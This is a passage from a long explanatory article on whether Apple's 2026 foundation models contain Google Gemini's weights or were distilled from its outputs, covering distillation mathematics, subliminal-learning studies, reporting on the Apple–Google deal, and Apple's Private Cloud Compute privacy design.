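All of these comparisons are with Apple's own models. None includes Gemini, although Apple used Gemini outputs to improve its models and must have had answers from both. A direct comparison would show how close Apple's models have come to Gemini. Apple has made comparisons with outside models before. In 2025, 9to5Mac reproduced an Apple chart comparing the company's on-device model with outside models on standard benchmarks.

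### The promised technical report

Apple promised a technical report "later this summer" with "updated evaluations and benchmarks", but doesn't seem to have published one. In its summary *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, DeepLearning.AI noted that there were no benchmark results yet, and that Apple had not disclosed Core Advanced's limits on input and output length or the details of its training data and methods. On 25 October, Simon wrote that Apple had still not released a model card for Core Advanced, the page where a developer normally describes a model and its performance. He compiled one himself from Apple's brief statements, his own measurements and other people's findings.

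Apple (2025) released the technical report on the previous year's models on 17 July, less than six weeks after announcing them, and added a note to the announcement saying that it had updated the figures to match. The June 2026 post has no such note. Its figures are for the models as they were at the start of the beta period, when Apple said it would keep improving them before release. Apple appears to have published no text or image scores for the versions that reached users in September.

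## How Gemini was used to train Apple's models

If Apple's account is right, an iPhone doesn't query Gemini when it answers a question, so Gemini can influence the answer only through the way Apple made its models. Apple could run a copy of a Gemini model unchanged, train a copy further, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a Gemini model's output.

Copying Gemini, training a copy further, and distilling Gemini into another model differ in where the resulting weights come from. If one of Gemini's weights is 0.50, it is still 0.50 in a copy and might be 0.48 after further training. A distilled model may have no matching weight, because it can differ from its teacher in size and design. Apple's product contains Gemini's weights, original or altered, if Apple runs a copy or starts from one, but not if Apple only trains its model on Gemini's outputs.

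Developers can also distill a teacher model into a student that starts from weights derived from the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that distillation often works better this way. So proof that Apple distilled Gemini would not show that Apple started with its own weights.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The term "distillation" and the standard method come from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who all worked at Google. They credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with showing earlier that one small model could learn what a large group of models had learned. They suspected that people hadn't explored the idea much because they tend to "identify the knowledge in a trained model with the learned parameter values". Hinton and colleagues preferred to think of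 knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a different set of weights can reproduce. In that sense, an Apple model could have much of Gemini's knowledge without containing any of its weights.

A language model gives each candidate for the next word a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of candidate *i*, and the sum runs over all the candidates. *T* is the temperature, normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Take the earlier sentence about the sister's flight, "it will probably be …", and suppose that the teacher considers only three words:

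| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| raining | 2 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| wet | 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| sunny | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The teacher's first choice is the same at both temperatures. The student also learns from the rest of the list, which shows that "wet" is a reasonable alternative and "sunny" a poor one. When the teacher gives its first choice nearly all the probability, the alternatives barely affect training. Raising the temperature increases their probabilities and so their effect.

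Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how far the student's probabilities *q* are from the teacher's *p*. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. An untrained student might give each of the three words a probability of one-third. At temperature 1, the three terms are then 0.460, −0.076 and −0.118, which add up to a loss of about 0.27.

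To reduce the loss, training moves each of the student's scores in proportion to the gap between *p* and *q*. (Strictly, it changes the weights, which change the scores.) If the student's scores all start at 0, one full-sized step moves them to 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. The student's probabilities are then 0.45 for "raining", 0.30 for "wet" and 0.25 for "sunny", and the loss falls to 0.12.

Hinton and colleagues got better results by also training the student on correct answers wherever they had them. Their combined loss amounts to

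*L* = *T*² × *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) + *λ* × (−ln *r*)

where *r* is the probability that the student gives the correct answer at temperature 1, and *λ* is a weight that usually worked best when it was small. They wrote the first term as a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that the student can't change. The factor *T*² makes up for the weaker corrections at high temperatures. In the example, the loss at temperature 2 is only 0.08, but multiplying it by 4 gives 0.31, which is close to the value at temperature 1.

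The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. They also tried removing every 3 from the images used for distillation. The smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, once the researchers had corrected its general tendency to rate 3 as unlikely. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

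Their next experiment used a slightly outdated version of the speech recognition model behind voice search on Google's Android phones. Averaging ten such models raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single distilled model reached 60.8%. Google was using distillation on voice software more than a decade before Siri AI.

### Learning from written answers

Distillation can also work without the teacher's probabilities. The teacher writes answers, and the student trains on them as it would on any other text. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) calls this hard-label distillation and calls probability matching soft-label distillation.

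Written answers carry less information per word than the teacher's probabilities do. If the teacher writes "raining", a full-sized training step raises the student's probability for that word from 0.33 to 0.58 and lowers the other two to 0.21 each. This one answer doesn't show that the teacher gave "wet" a much higher probability than "sunny". But over a hundred answers, the teacher would write "raining" about 67 times, "wet" 24 times and "sunny" 9 times, so a student with enough examples can learn roughly the same probabilities from text alone.

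The text can include the teacher's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer. For example, a model asked when to leave for the airport to collect a passenger might write that the flight lands at 18:40, that passport control and luggage take 40 minutes and that the drive takes 25, and then answer 18:55. A student trained on these steps, rather than on the answer alone, can learn a method that also works for other flights. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), developers now use such reasoning, along with other text from a teacher, to pass reasoning ability to smaller models.

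In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. This corrects the student in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which a collection of polished answers might never cover. Tang and colleagues used the reverse KL divergence, *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), which especially penalises a student for favouring words to which the teacher gives low probability.

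### Apple's training recipe

Apple outlined its own training on its research site in June. It gave few details, but the order is clear:

1. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict material from a very large body of data. Apple did this on "the latest generation of cloud TPU accelerators". TPUs are AI chips that Google designs and rents out, so Google's hardware was part of the process from the start.
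2. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of requests with good answers.
3. Reinforcement learning, in several stages. The model tries out answers, some scoring method rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely.
4. Compression, using the quantization-aware training described earlier, together with other adjustments for the chips that each model runs on.

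All five models shared a common starting point before Apple specialised them.

Apple could have used Gemini's outputs in any of the first three stages: as ordinary text in pre-training, as example answers in fine-tuning, or as ratings of its own models' answers in reinforcement learning. Apple says its training data includes public information, data licensed or bought from others, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data (material generated by software). Gemini's answers would count as synthetic data, but so would text from Apple's own older models, so the list doesn't show whether or where Apple used Gemini's outputs. Apple says it did not use its users' private data or their interactions with its products. The outline doesn't mention distillation.

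### What Subramanya said

Amar Subramanya, Apple's head of AI, made the statement about Gemini's outputs at the press session on 8 June. He described four models (two on-device models, AFM 3 Cloud and the image model) and then explained how Apple had made them. In 9to5Mac's transcript, they were "trained using proprietary data, and refined using outwards from Gemini frontier models". "Outwards" must be a mishearing of "outputs", the word MacRumors printed. The MacRumors version also includes "with reinforcement learning" after "proprietary data".

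The two transcripts are not fully independent. MacRumors credited 9to5Mac for the talk, and both transcripts list "invitation" among the new features, where Subramanya almost certainly said "dictation". MacRumors may have used a fuller version of the same transcript or checked a recording. The disagreement matters little here, because Apple's own outline confirms the reinforcement learning, and in both transcripts Gemini's outputs were used to refine the four models.

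Subramanya did not use the word "distillation" in either version. MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution was "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini", and *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* then quoted that phrase as if Subramanya had said it. AppleInsider's *Apple's new foundation models don't contain a drop of Gemini* paraphrased him as describing distillation from "loaned" Gemini models, and MacStories guessed that Apple had used distillation. The term is fair in the broad sense, which covers any training on another model's outputs. But MacRumors inferred that Apple did not adopt Gemini wholesale, and readers of the DeepLearning.AI summary would take that claim for an admission by Apple.

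"Refined" suggests that Apple already had working models and used Gemini to improve them, most likely in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it doesn't indicate what weights those models started from. Subramanya didn't say which Gemini models he meant, though "frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable ones. For the image model, the outputs may have been pictures or written descriptions of pictures, but the published accounts don't specify which. Subramanya described AFM 3 Cloud Pro separately and didn't say how Apple had trained it.

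### Apple's access to Gemini

Eleven weeks earlier, in March 2026, The Information had reported in *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres. The publication already knew that Apple could fine-tune a version of Gemini to respond the way Apple wanted. It now reported that Apple could also use Gemini to produce smaller models, either for particular tasks or to run on Apple devices. The source was one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the arrangement.

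According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, Gemini writes high-quality answers together with its chain of thought, and these become training data for a smaller model. The Information also reported that Gemini, which Google builds for chatbots and business software, doesn't always fit Apple's plans for Siri, and that Apple's own team was still building models in parallel. The Decoder overstated the similarity when it wrote that the smaller versions give the same answers as Gemini and arrive at them the same way. A model that fits on a phone can't match everything a frontier model does, and even on handwritten digits, Hinton's student model made a few more errors than its teacher.

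Gruber (2026), who writes Daring Fireball, found the access interesting but not surprising. He took it as a sign that the deal went much deeper than white-labelling, in which one company sells another's product under its own name. For him, the clearest evidence was that Apple would run, or at least had the right to run, the Gemini-based models in its own Private Cloud Compute data centres.

The Information's March report cited an anonymous source on what Apple was allowed to do, and in June Subramanya confirmed that Apple had done part of it. He did not mention fine-tuned copies of Gemini or its chain of thought, so the March report is the only evidence for those. The right to fine-tune Gemini would let Apple start from Gemini's weights, but Apple may or may not have done so.

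Apple has not said which form of distillation it used. Complete access to Gemini would have allowed any of them, because a company that runs a model itself can read all the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Paying customers of an ordinary online AI service typically get the written answer and at most a few of those probabilities.

Apple would probably not store all of Gemini's probabilities. Simon found that the tokenizer of AFM 3 Core Advanced, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a vocabulary of 262,144 entries. At two bytes per probability, a full set takes about half a megabyte for every token. A 500-token answer would need about 260 MB, compared with a couple of kilobytes for the text. Developers therefore often keep only the most likely tokens at each step, as Tang and colleagues explain, or run the teacher alongside the student during training. Apple could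 practically run the two together if it had Gemini in its own data centres.

Simon's measurement also showed that Apple's model uses the vocabulary of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Probability matching is simplest when teacher and student share a vocabulary, because every entry in the teacher's list then has a counterpart in the student's. Tang and colleagues had to restrict the comparison to tokens on which both tokenizers agreed when they paired models from different families. If Apple's Gemini teacher also uses the Gemma 3 vocabulary, Apple avoided that problem. But Apple could have adopted Google's vocabulary for many other reasons, such as good coverage of the world's languages, so this is weak evidence that it matched probabilities.

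### Skills, style and errors

A student model picks up whatever appears in the teacher model's outputs. The goal is to transfer skills, and Apple presumably wanted better reasoning and better answers in many languages, but the student also picks up the teacher's style. If the teacher often opens with a one-line summary followed by three bullet points, a student trained on thousands of its answers will tend to do the same, unless later training changes the habit.

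Errors transfer in the same way. If Gemini gives the wrong year for a treaty in a training answer, the student is trained to treat that year as correct. *Multi-source Transfer Learning with Convolutional Neural Networks for Lung Pattern Analysis* (2016) describes this for a network that learned to classify lung tissue in medical images from the combined predictions of many networks. According to the paper, the student started from random weights and "will even learn to make similar mistakes", though it would probably have made them anyway because its ability is more limited. An error that Siri AI shares with Gemini is therefore poor evidence of where Siri AI got it, especially since both companies train on much of the same public web.

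Once Apple has finished training its models, later corrections to Gemini don't reach them unless Apple trains them again on newer outputs. Apple's other training can also override what the models learned from Gemini. A model that is also trained on proprietary data and with reinforcement learning may give different answers from Gemini, and may do better on Apple's own tasks.

### Hidden traits

A developer can check a teacher model's answers for wrong dates or unwanted phrases before training a student model on them. But some traits seem to pass to the student even when nothing in the text refers to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They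 discard any reply containing anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names the cat more often than it did before training.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when teacher and student had the same starting weights, and their explanation depends on that shared start. Giving the teacher a preference for cats shifts its weights in one direction. When a student with the same starting weights learns to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction, and it picks up some of the preference. In a model with unrelated weights, the same shift would have a different effect or none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that the effect occurs primarily when the two models share starting weights.

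The rule has exceptions. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of trials on small open models and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference for the target animal than any student in a control group. This happened in 97% of trials when the teacher and student were the same model, and the typical increase in those trials was 35 percentage points. When the teacher and student came from different model families, it happened in 14% of trials, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. The cross-family effect was small, but it appeared more than three times as often as chance would plausibly explain.

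Part of the explanation may simply be how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher began its lists with each number, then drew new numbers at random with the same frequencies. These random lists still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. The teacher's preference for bears apparently makes some numbers slightly more common, and a student can pick up the preference from those frequencies.

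Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In their tests, it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the surrounding text. One student model named the wolf in 50% of its replies when the test began with the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them, compared with a normal rate of 9%. However, Tang and colleagues transferred a preference while training all the weights of a small model, so adapters can't be the whole explanation.

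The risk for Apple depends on training details it hasn't published. Hidden traits could pass over fairly easily if its models began from Gemini's weights, but the experiments suggest a much weaker effect if they began from Apple's own. Probability matching would increase the risk, since Tang and colleagues found that it passed on preferences more consistently than written text did, and with less training. Most of this research looked at whether models far smaller than Gemini picked up a fondness for some animal, and none of it tested Apple's models. Still, it means Apple couldn't be sure of removing every unwanted trait just by reading Gemini's answers.

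### Distillation with and without permission

Apple distilled Gemini under a contract with Google, but other companies have alledgedly done so without one. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models, including Gemini. The agencies objected that the companies had gained access without authorisation and broken the American developers' terms of use. They called distillation itself "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research".

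According to the agencies, the companies sent requests through a grey market of intermediaries that hid the requests' origin, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies alleged that MiniMax had copied chain-of-thought reasoning and other abilities from several American models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They listed extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics. If The Information is right, Apple received Gemini's reasoning as part of what it paid for. The Decoder had already written in March that Apple was paying for what Chinese companies were allegedly doing in secret.

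China rejected the accusations. A day after the advisory came out, ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry had urged the US to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". The ministry attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. Some of the advisory's many details conflict. It dates DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as supposedly copied in that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The dates or the list must contain an error, though this doesn't refute the broader charge.

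The same answer from Gemini changes a student model's weights in the same way whether or not the developer had permission to use it. But permission can affect the quality of the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to anyone they suspect of unauthorised distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. Apple had Google's consent and, according to The Information, a Gemini model in its own data centres, so it had no reason to expect altered answers.

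## Do Apple's models contain Gemini itself?

If Apple only trained its models on Gemini's answers, they contain none of Gemini's weights. But Apple has not disclosed what weights it started from, and people who have read its June statements closely disagree. AppleInsider concluded that the models are "all-Apple through-and-through". Macworld's *How much Gemini is really inside Siri AI?* (2026) says Apple seems to have started with Gemini's own models and rebuilt them. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* calls them "cousins of Gemini", which could describe either models trained on Gemini's answers or retrained copies of Gemini.

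### The case for Apple's own weights

Apple calls all five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Most people would take "custom-built" to mean built from the ground up, but the full phrase could also describe a Gemini model that Google had reworked to Apple's order. Such a model would also be consistent with Federighi's denial that Apple uses any model Google deploys to its customers, as long as Google supplied that version to nobody else.

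Subramanya's account of the training is stronger evidence that Apple's models don't contain Gemini. He said that Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. If those models had started as Gemini, it would be odd to credit only the outputs. But he didn't say what the models were before Apple trained them. His statement would also be accurate if Apple had taken a small Gemini model, trained it further on its own data and then refined it with answers from a much larger Gemini model. He also didn't say whose proprietary data it was.

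The designs of Core Advanced and AFM 3 Cloud come from Apple's own research. Weights made for one design can't be used directly in another, but engineers can convert them. Apple's published pruning method starts from a trained dense model, and a common way to make a mixture of experts is to copy one trained block several times and train further so the copies become different. iDrop News wrote that the models were "designed from scratch" to Apple's specifications, which may well be true of the design but doesn't establish where the weights came from.

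AppleInsider concludes that users "never touch a drop of Google code". Weights are not code in the ordinary sense, so this could be true even if all the models' weights came from Google. AppleInsider also wrote that Apple had used Gemini "through distillation and training, not full replacement", but Apple could have used some Gemini weights without a full replacement.

Apple's research post provides better support, because it describes how the company "significantly scaled pre-training" for this generation. A company that had received a finished Gemini model would need much less pre-training. "Pre-training" can also mean continuing to train somebody else's model on new text, but Apple's sentence reads more naturally as a description of training its own.

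Even so, Apple could have ended the argument by saying that it had trained the models from scratch. The obvious place to say so was the press session on 8 June, where Federighi began by listing what Apple doesn't take from Google. Perhaps he avoided saying so because it wasn't true. The contract with Google may also limit what Apple can say.

### The case for Gemini's weights

The January statement used the phrase "based on". Engineers often use that phrase for a model that began with another model's weights, but it can also describe distillation. The companies were also announcing a plan, five months before Apple presented the result.

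By the June keynote, Apple was using looser wording. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple had developed the models with Google "using the technologies behind the Gemini family". Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page uses almost the same phrase for Gemma, Google's family of open models, which it describes as "built from the same technology that powers our Gemini models". Google evidently doesn't reserve this wording for Gemini itself, so the keynote adds little evidence that Apple's models contain Gemini.

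A stronger hint comes from Apple's research post, where Apple wrote that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" and only later diverged in design and purpose. Apple didn't say what the foundation was, but if it was a set of weights, a Gemini model is an obvious candidate for the source.

Elsewhere in the post, Apple uses the word "foundation" for a design, the 2025 Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts. It almost certainly doesn't mean a design here, because the models ended up with different ones. It could mean the same data and training recipe, or an early Apple model. The remark comes right after the sentence about pre-training, so the most likely reading is probably that Apple pre-trained one starting model and developed the others from it.

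Deriving all five models from one set of weights would take some work, whoever made them. Depending on the original model's size, engineers might have to shrink it to 3 billion parameters for Core and spread it over many experts to reach 20 billion for Core Advanced. The image model may share only the part that interprets the request, since Apple says it "draws on the broader Apple Foundation Model family" for guidance.

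If the foundation was a set of weights, the five models have the same origin, so either all of them began as Gemini or none did. It would then be hard to justify calling four of them Apple's and the fifth Google's.

Federighi never denied that the models themselves were based on Gemini. From this, Macworld inferred that Apple took Gemini's models, rebuilt them for its own chips and "retrained them with its own data, weights, and guardrails". This is a reasonable guess, since Apple chooses its words carefully, but an omission is weak evidence. Macworld's wording is also confused, because a model with entirely new weights would no longer contain Gemini's.

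Macworld compared the result to Apple's use of Unix, an older operating system, as the core of Mac OS X. The comparison suits Macworld's conclusion, but Apple built Mac OS X on existing Unix code, and whether it built its models on existing Gemini weights is disputed.

Lovejoy repeated Macworld's claim in a stronger form. He wrote that Macworld had concluded that four of the models are custom versions of Gemini and that the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, is "essentially Google's standard model", though probably with different training data. Macworld had said only that Cloud Pro was probably trained on both companies' proprietary data or differed from the rest in some other way. The claim that Cloud Pro is a standard Gemini model is also hard to reconcile with Federighi's denial, and if Google had trained it on different data, its weights would not be the standard ones.

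### What the shared vocabulary adds

The only evidence from measurement is that Core Advanced shares its vocabulary with Gemma 3. Simon called the tokenizer the one part of Google that can be measured from outside. A language model has a row of weights for each entry in its vocabulary. Replacing the vocabulary means replacing those rows and retraining the model to use them, so a team that began with Google's weights would probably keep Google's vocabulary.

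Distillation could explain the shared vocabulary too, and since Gemma is public, Apple could have taken the vocabulary without any deal. Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much the discovery should count:

odds afterwards = odds before × *P*(*E* | *G*) / *P*(*E* | not *G*)

Here *E* is the evidence, *G* is the claim that the model began with Gemini's weights, and *P*(*E* | *G*) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. Suppose Apple would have ended up with this vocabulary 90% of the time if it had started from Gemini, and 45% of the time if it had only distilled Gemini. Even odds would then become two to one in favor of *G*. If the second figure were 75%, they would become only 1.2 to one. These percentages are guesses, but any plausible choice leaves both explanations possible.

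Simon also found that the two small safety models running beside Core Advanced have a different, smaller vocabulary, so Apple hasn't adopted Gemma's vocabulary for all its models. This makes it a little more likely that the Gemma vocabulary came with the Google collaboration, whatever form that took.

### AFM 3 Cloud Pro

Cloud Pro is the model most likely to have begun as Gemini. Subramanya left it out when he credited Gemini's outputs, then said it had "quality similar to Gemini frontier models", according to 9to5Mac's transcript. It is also the only one of the five models that runs in Google's cloud.

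Subramanya's omission of Cloud Pro doesn't show that Apple trained it differently. In the same sentence, he said that Apple had built the other four models for its own chips. Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips, so he would have had to leave it out even if Apple had trained it the same way. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* states that Apple distilled all five models from Gemini. That may be right, but Subramanya said it only of the other four.

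"Similar" is an odd word to use for a model that is Gemini, though a natural one for a modified version. It could also describe a very good student. Reaching that level in one generation would be a big achievement for a company whose assistant had been failing a fifth or more of requests in early 2025, and starting from Gemini's weights would make it much easier. On the other hand, Apple's graders were only about 10% more satisfied with Cloud Pro's text answers than with those of AFM 3 Cloud. If Cloud Pro is close to Gemini on such prompts, AFM 3 Cloud can't be very far behind, and Subramanya did credit Gemini's outputs for that one. (Everyday prompts may not be hard enough to separate the two.)

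Cloud Pro's use of Google's cloud isn't strong evidence that it contains Gemini either. According to Macworld, Cloud Pro runs there because it needs more power than Apple's own servers can provide, which would be true of any sufficiently large model, whoever trained it.

Reporters have guessed at the answer. In an early version of its post on the models, MacStories suggested that AFM 3 Cloud was based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Cloud Pro on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the image model on Google's Nano Banana Pro. MacStories presented this as an inference, and it seems to have been removed from a later version. Welch (2026), in *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, wrote for Bloomberg that Gemini models "underpinned" many of Apple's new features. "Underpinned" is no more precise than "based on", and Welch had heard the same executives as everyone else at the session.

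### The 1.2-trillion-parameter model

Many articles describe a specific Gemini model inside Siri and give its size and price. Those figures come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (5 November 2025), which cited unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. It reported that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a 1.2-trillion-parameter model to help run the new Siri. The companies were still finalising the agreement at the time. According to 9to5Mac, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman had reported a few days earlier that Google beat Anthropic on price, not model quality.

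A model of that size has 60 times as many parameters as Core Advanced. Even at 2 bits per weight, it would take up 300 GB, which is 25 times the working memory of the iPhones that run Core Advanced, so it could only run on a server. If the on-device models contain any of Gemini's weights, those weights must come from a much smaller Gemini model or from a large one that was drastically cut down.

By January, Bloomberg's reporting was more detailed. According to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, which drew mainly on Bloomberg, Google had modified the 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model to run on Apple's servers. Apple internally called the modified model Apple Foundation Models version 10. A more capable version 11 would follow with iOS 27 and might run on Google's servers.

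The internal name considerably weakens the case that the models' weights are Apple's own. If the report is right, Apple was already calling a modified Gemini model an Apple Foundation Model before it announced Siri AI, so the name of the finished models doesn't show where their weights came from.

Cloud Pro resembles version 11 more than version 10, because it arrived with iOS 27 and runs in Google's cloud. Bloomberg's size figure was for version 10, so Cloud Pro does not necessarily have 1.2 trillion parameters, even if it is a Gemini model. MacTrast's *Apple's Upcoming More Capable Siri to Be Powered By Google's Gemini* relayed Bloomberg's report that Apple saw Google's model as a stopgap while it developed its own 1-trillion-parameter cloud model, which it hoped to have ready as early as 2026. Cloud Pro could be that model, refined with Google's help, although Cloud Pro fits the reports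 about version 11 better.

Later coverage has repeated the November figures without confirming them. On the day of the keynote, The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* described Siri AI as running on a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, licensed for roughly $1 billion a year. But *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a January Financial Times report that the deal was a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. The companies didn't disclose the terms. The reported price doesn't establish whether Apple's models contain Gemini's weights, because $1 billion a year could pay for a copy of Gemini, a large amount of computing, or both.

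### Side-by-side tests

If Siri AI contained Gemini, one might expect the two assistants to behave alike. *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini* (Bhutani, 2026) reports a June test of both on the same everyday tasks, using the developer beta of iOS 27. One task was to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended in a text message, check whether it would be open and arrange lunch there. Siri AI found the message, looked up the opening hours and drafted an email ready to send, all without a mistake.

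The Gemini assistant couldn't find the message, although Bhutani had given it access to his messages. It also failed several times to find a test invitation in his email. It got the opening hours right, but it wrote the reply in the chat instead of as an email draft. The exchange took about five minutes. Bhutani then asked for help planning his day, and Siri AI found overdue tasks in one email and a reminder to respond to an invitation in another.

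In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Singh (2026) compared Siri AI on an iPhone with Gemini on a Google Pixel phone. He used them in India in October, after the release of iOS 27. When he asked Gemini to add a task to TickTick, his to-do app, it put the task in Google Tasks without asking. Siri AI read out his TickTick list and added entries to it without his having to name the app each time. It could also fill a shopping cart in Blinkit, an Indian grocery app. Singh attributed the difference to which apps each assistant can work with, and noted that Gemini connects to more apps in North America.

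Both writers preferred Siri AI, but their results provide almost no evidence about its weights. An assistant that can't find a text message will fail the lunch task however good its model is. If Apple had put an exact copy of Gemini behind Siri AI's search index and app connections, Siri AI would probably still have won both comparisons.

Differences in wording are no more helpful, because a model doesn't always agree with itself. In the earlier weather example, the teacher gave "raining", "wet" and "sunny" probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the same model chooses that word twice at random, the chance of getting the same word both times is

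0.67² + 0.24² + 0.09² ≈ 0.51

The two answers would differ at that word about half the time, even though every weight was identical.

Similar answers to easy questions are little evidence that the models are related. Grabham (2026), in *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, put ten questions to both assistants, most of them adapted from ChatGPT's suggestions. One asked how many sheep are left if a farmer has 17 and "all but 9" die. Another asked the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Gemini answered nine sheep and five cents, as almost any good model would, so agreement on such questions is about equally likely whether or not the models are related.

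Questions with many acceptable answers would be more revealing, especially if researchers asked the models directly instead of going through the assistants. Simon pointed out that any script on a Mac can call Apple's on-device model directly. With enough questions, researchers might show that it resembles Gemini more than other companies' models. But a model distilled from Gemini would also resemble it, so the result wouldn't show whether Apple's model contains Gemini itself or was distilled from it.

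The research on hidden traits suggests a cleverer test, because such traits pass far more readily between models with the same starting weights. Researchers could repeat the experiment with cats and lists of numbers, using Gemini as the teacher and Apple's model as the student. Even a clear result would be open to argument because Apple has done so much training since. Outsiders can't run the test anyway, because Apple stopped letting developers train their own adapters for the on-device model in this year's operating systems, as Simon reported.

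Comparing the weights themselves would be much more conclusive. For two matching lists of weights *a* and *b*, a standard measure of similarity is

*s* = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²)

The score *s* is 1 when the lists are proportional and close to 0 when long lists are unrelated. If three of Gemini's weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.10, and further training has moved them to 0.48, −0.23 and 0.12, then *s* is 0.997. With only three numbers that could be luck, but unrelated lists of 10 million weights would typically score within about 0.0003 of zero. Pruning and rearranging a model would make the matching lists harder to find, and heavy retraining would lower the score, though the comparison would often still show that the models were related. Apple's licence forbids the reverse engineering this would require, and Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so for now only the two companies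 can make the comparison.

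## When a request runs on Google's computers

Cloud Pro runs on machines in Google's data centres, wherever its weights came from. That doesn't mean Google can read what people ask Siri, even if Google also supplied the model.

With the ChatGPT extension, OpenAI supplies the model and the machine, and it can read the request. With AFM 3 Cloud, Apple supplies both, and it says nobody can read the request, including its own staff. With Cloud Pro, Apple's model runs on Google's machine, and Apple says neither company can read the request, a claim that depends on Private Cloud Compute.

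### The five requirements

A messaging service can use end-to-end encryption because its servers only pass messages along. An AI server has to work on the request itself, so it needs the readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post from June 2024, lists five requirements for giving a server that text without exposing it to anyone:

1. Stateless computation: the server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even in logs. This prevents a store of old requests from building up, which someone could steal, search or train a model on.
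2. Enforceable guarantees: technology has to impose the rules, because a company can break or forget a policy. Apple's example is the load balancer, the equipment that spreads requests among servers. At an ordinary service it might record thousands of readable requests while engineers look for a fault. In PCC it has no key to decrypt them.
3. No privileged runtime access: staff have no remote login or debugging tool that gets around the protections, even during an outage. This stops an administrator, or a criminal with an administrator's password, from copying data.
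4. Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one chosen person without attacking the whole system, which somebody would probably notice.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run that same software. This prevents Apple from publishing one program and running another.

Non-targetability is the least familiar of these. A phone encrypts each request for a limited group of servers, and the load balancer that proposes the group doesn't know who is asking. Suppose there were 10,000 servers and each request went out encrypted for 50 of them, chosen at random. An attacker who controlled one server and intercepted all the traffic could decrypt 50 in 10,000 requests, or 0.5%. For someone who made 100 requests, the chance that the attacker could read at least one would be

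1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The numbers are invented to illustrate the limits of the protection. The attacker may well read some requests, but can't choose whose.

### From the iPhone to Google Cloud

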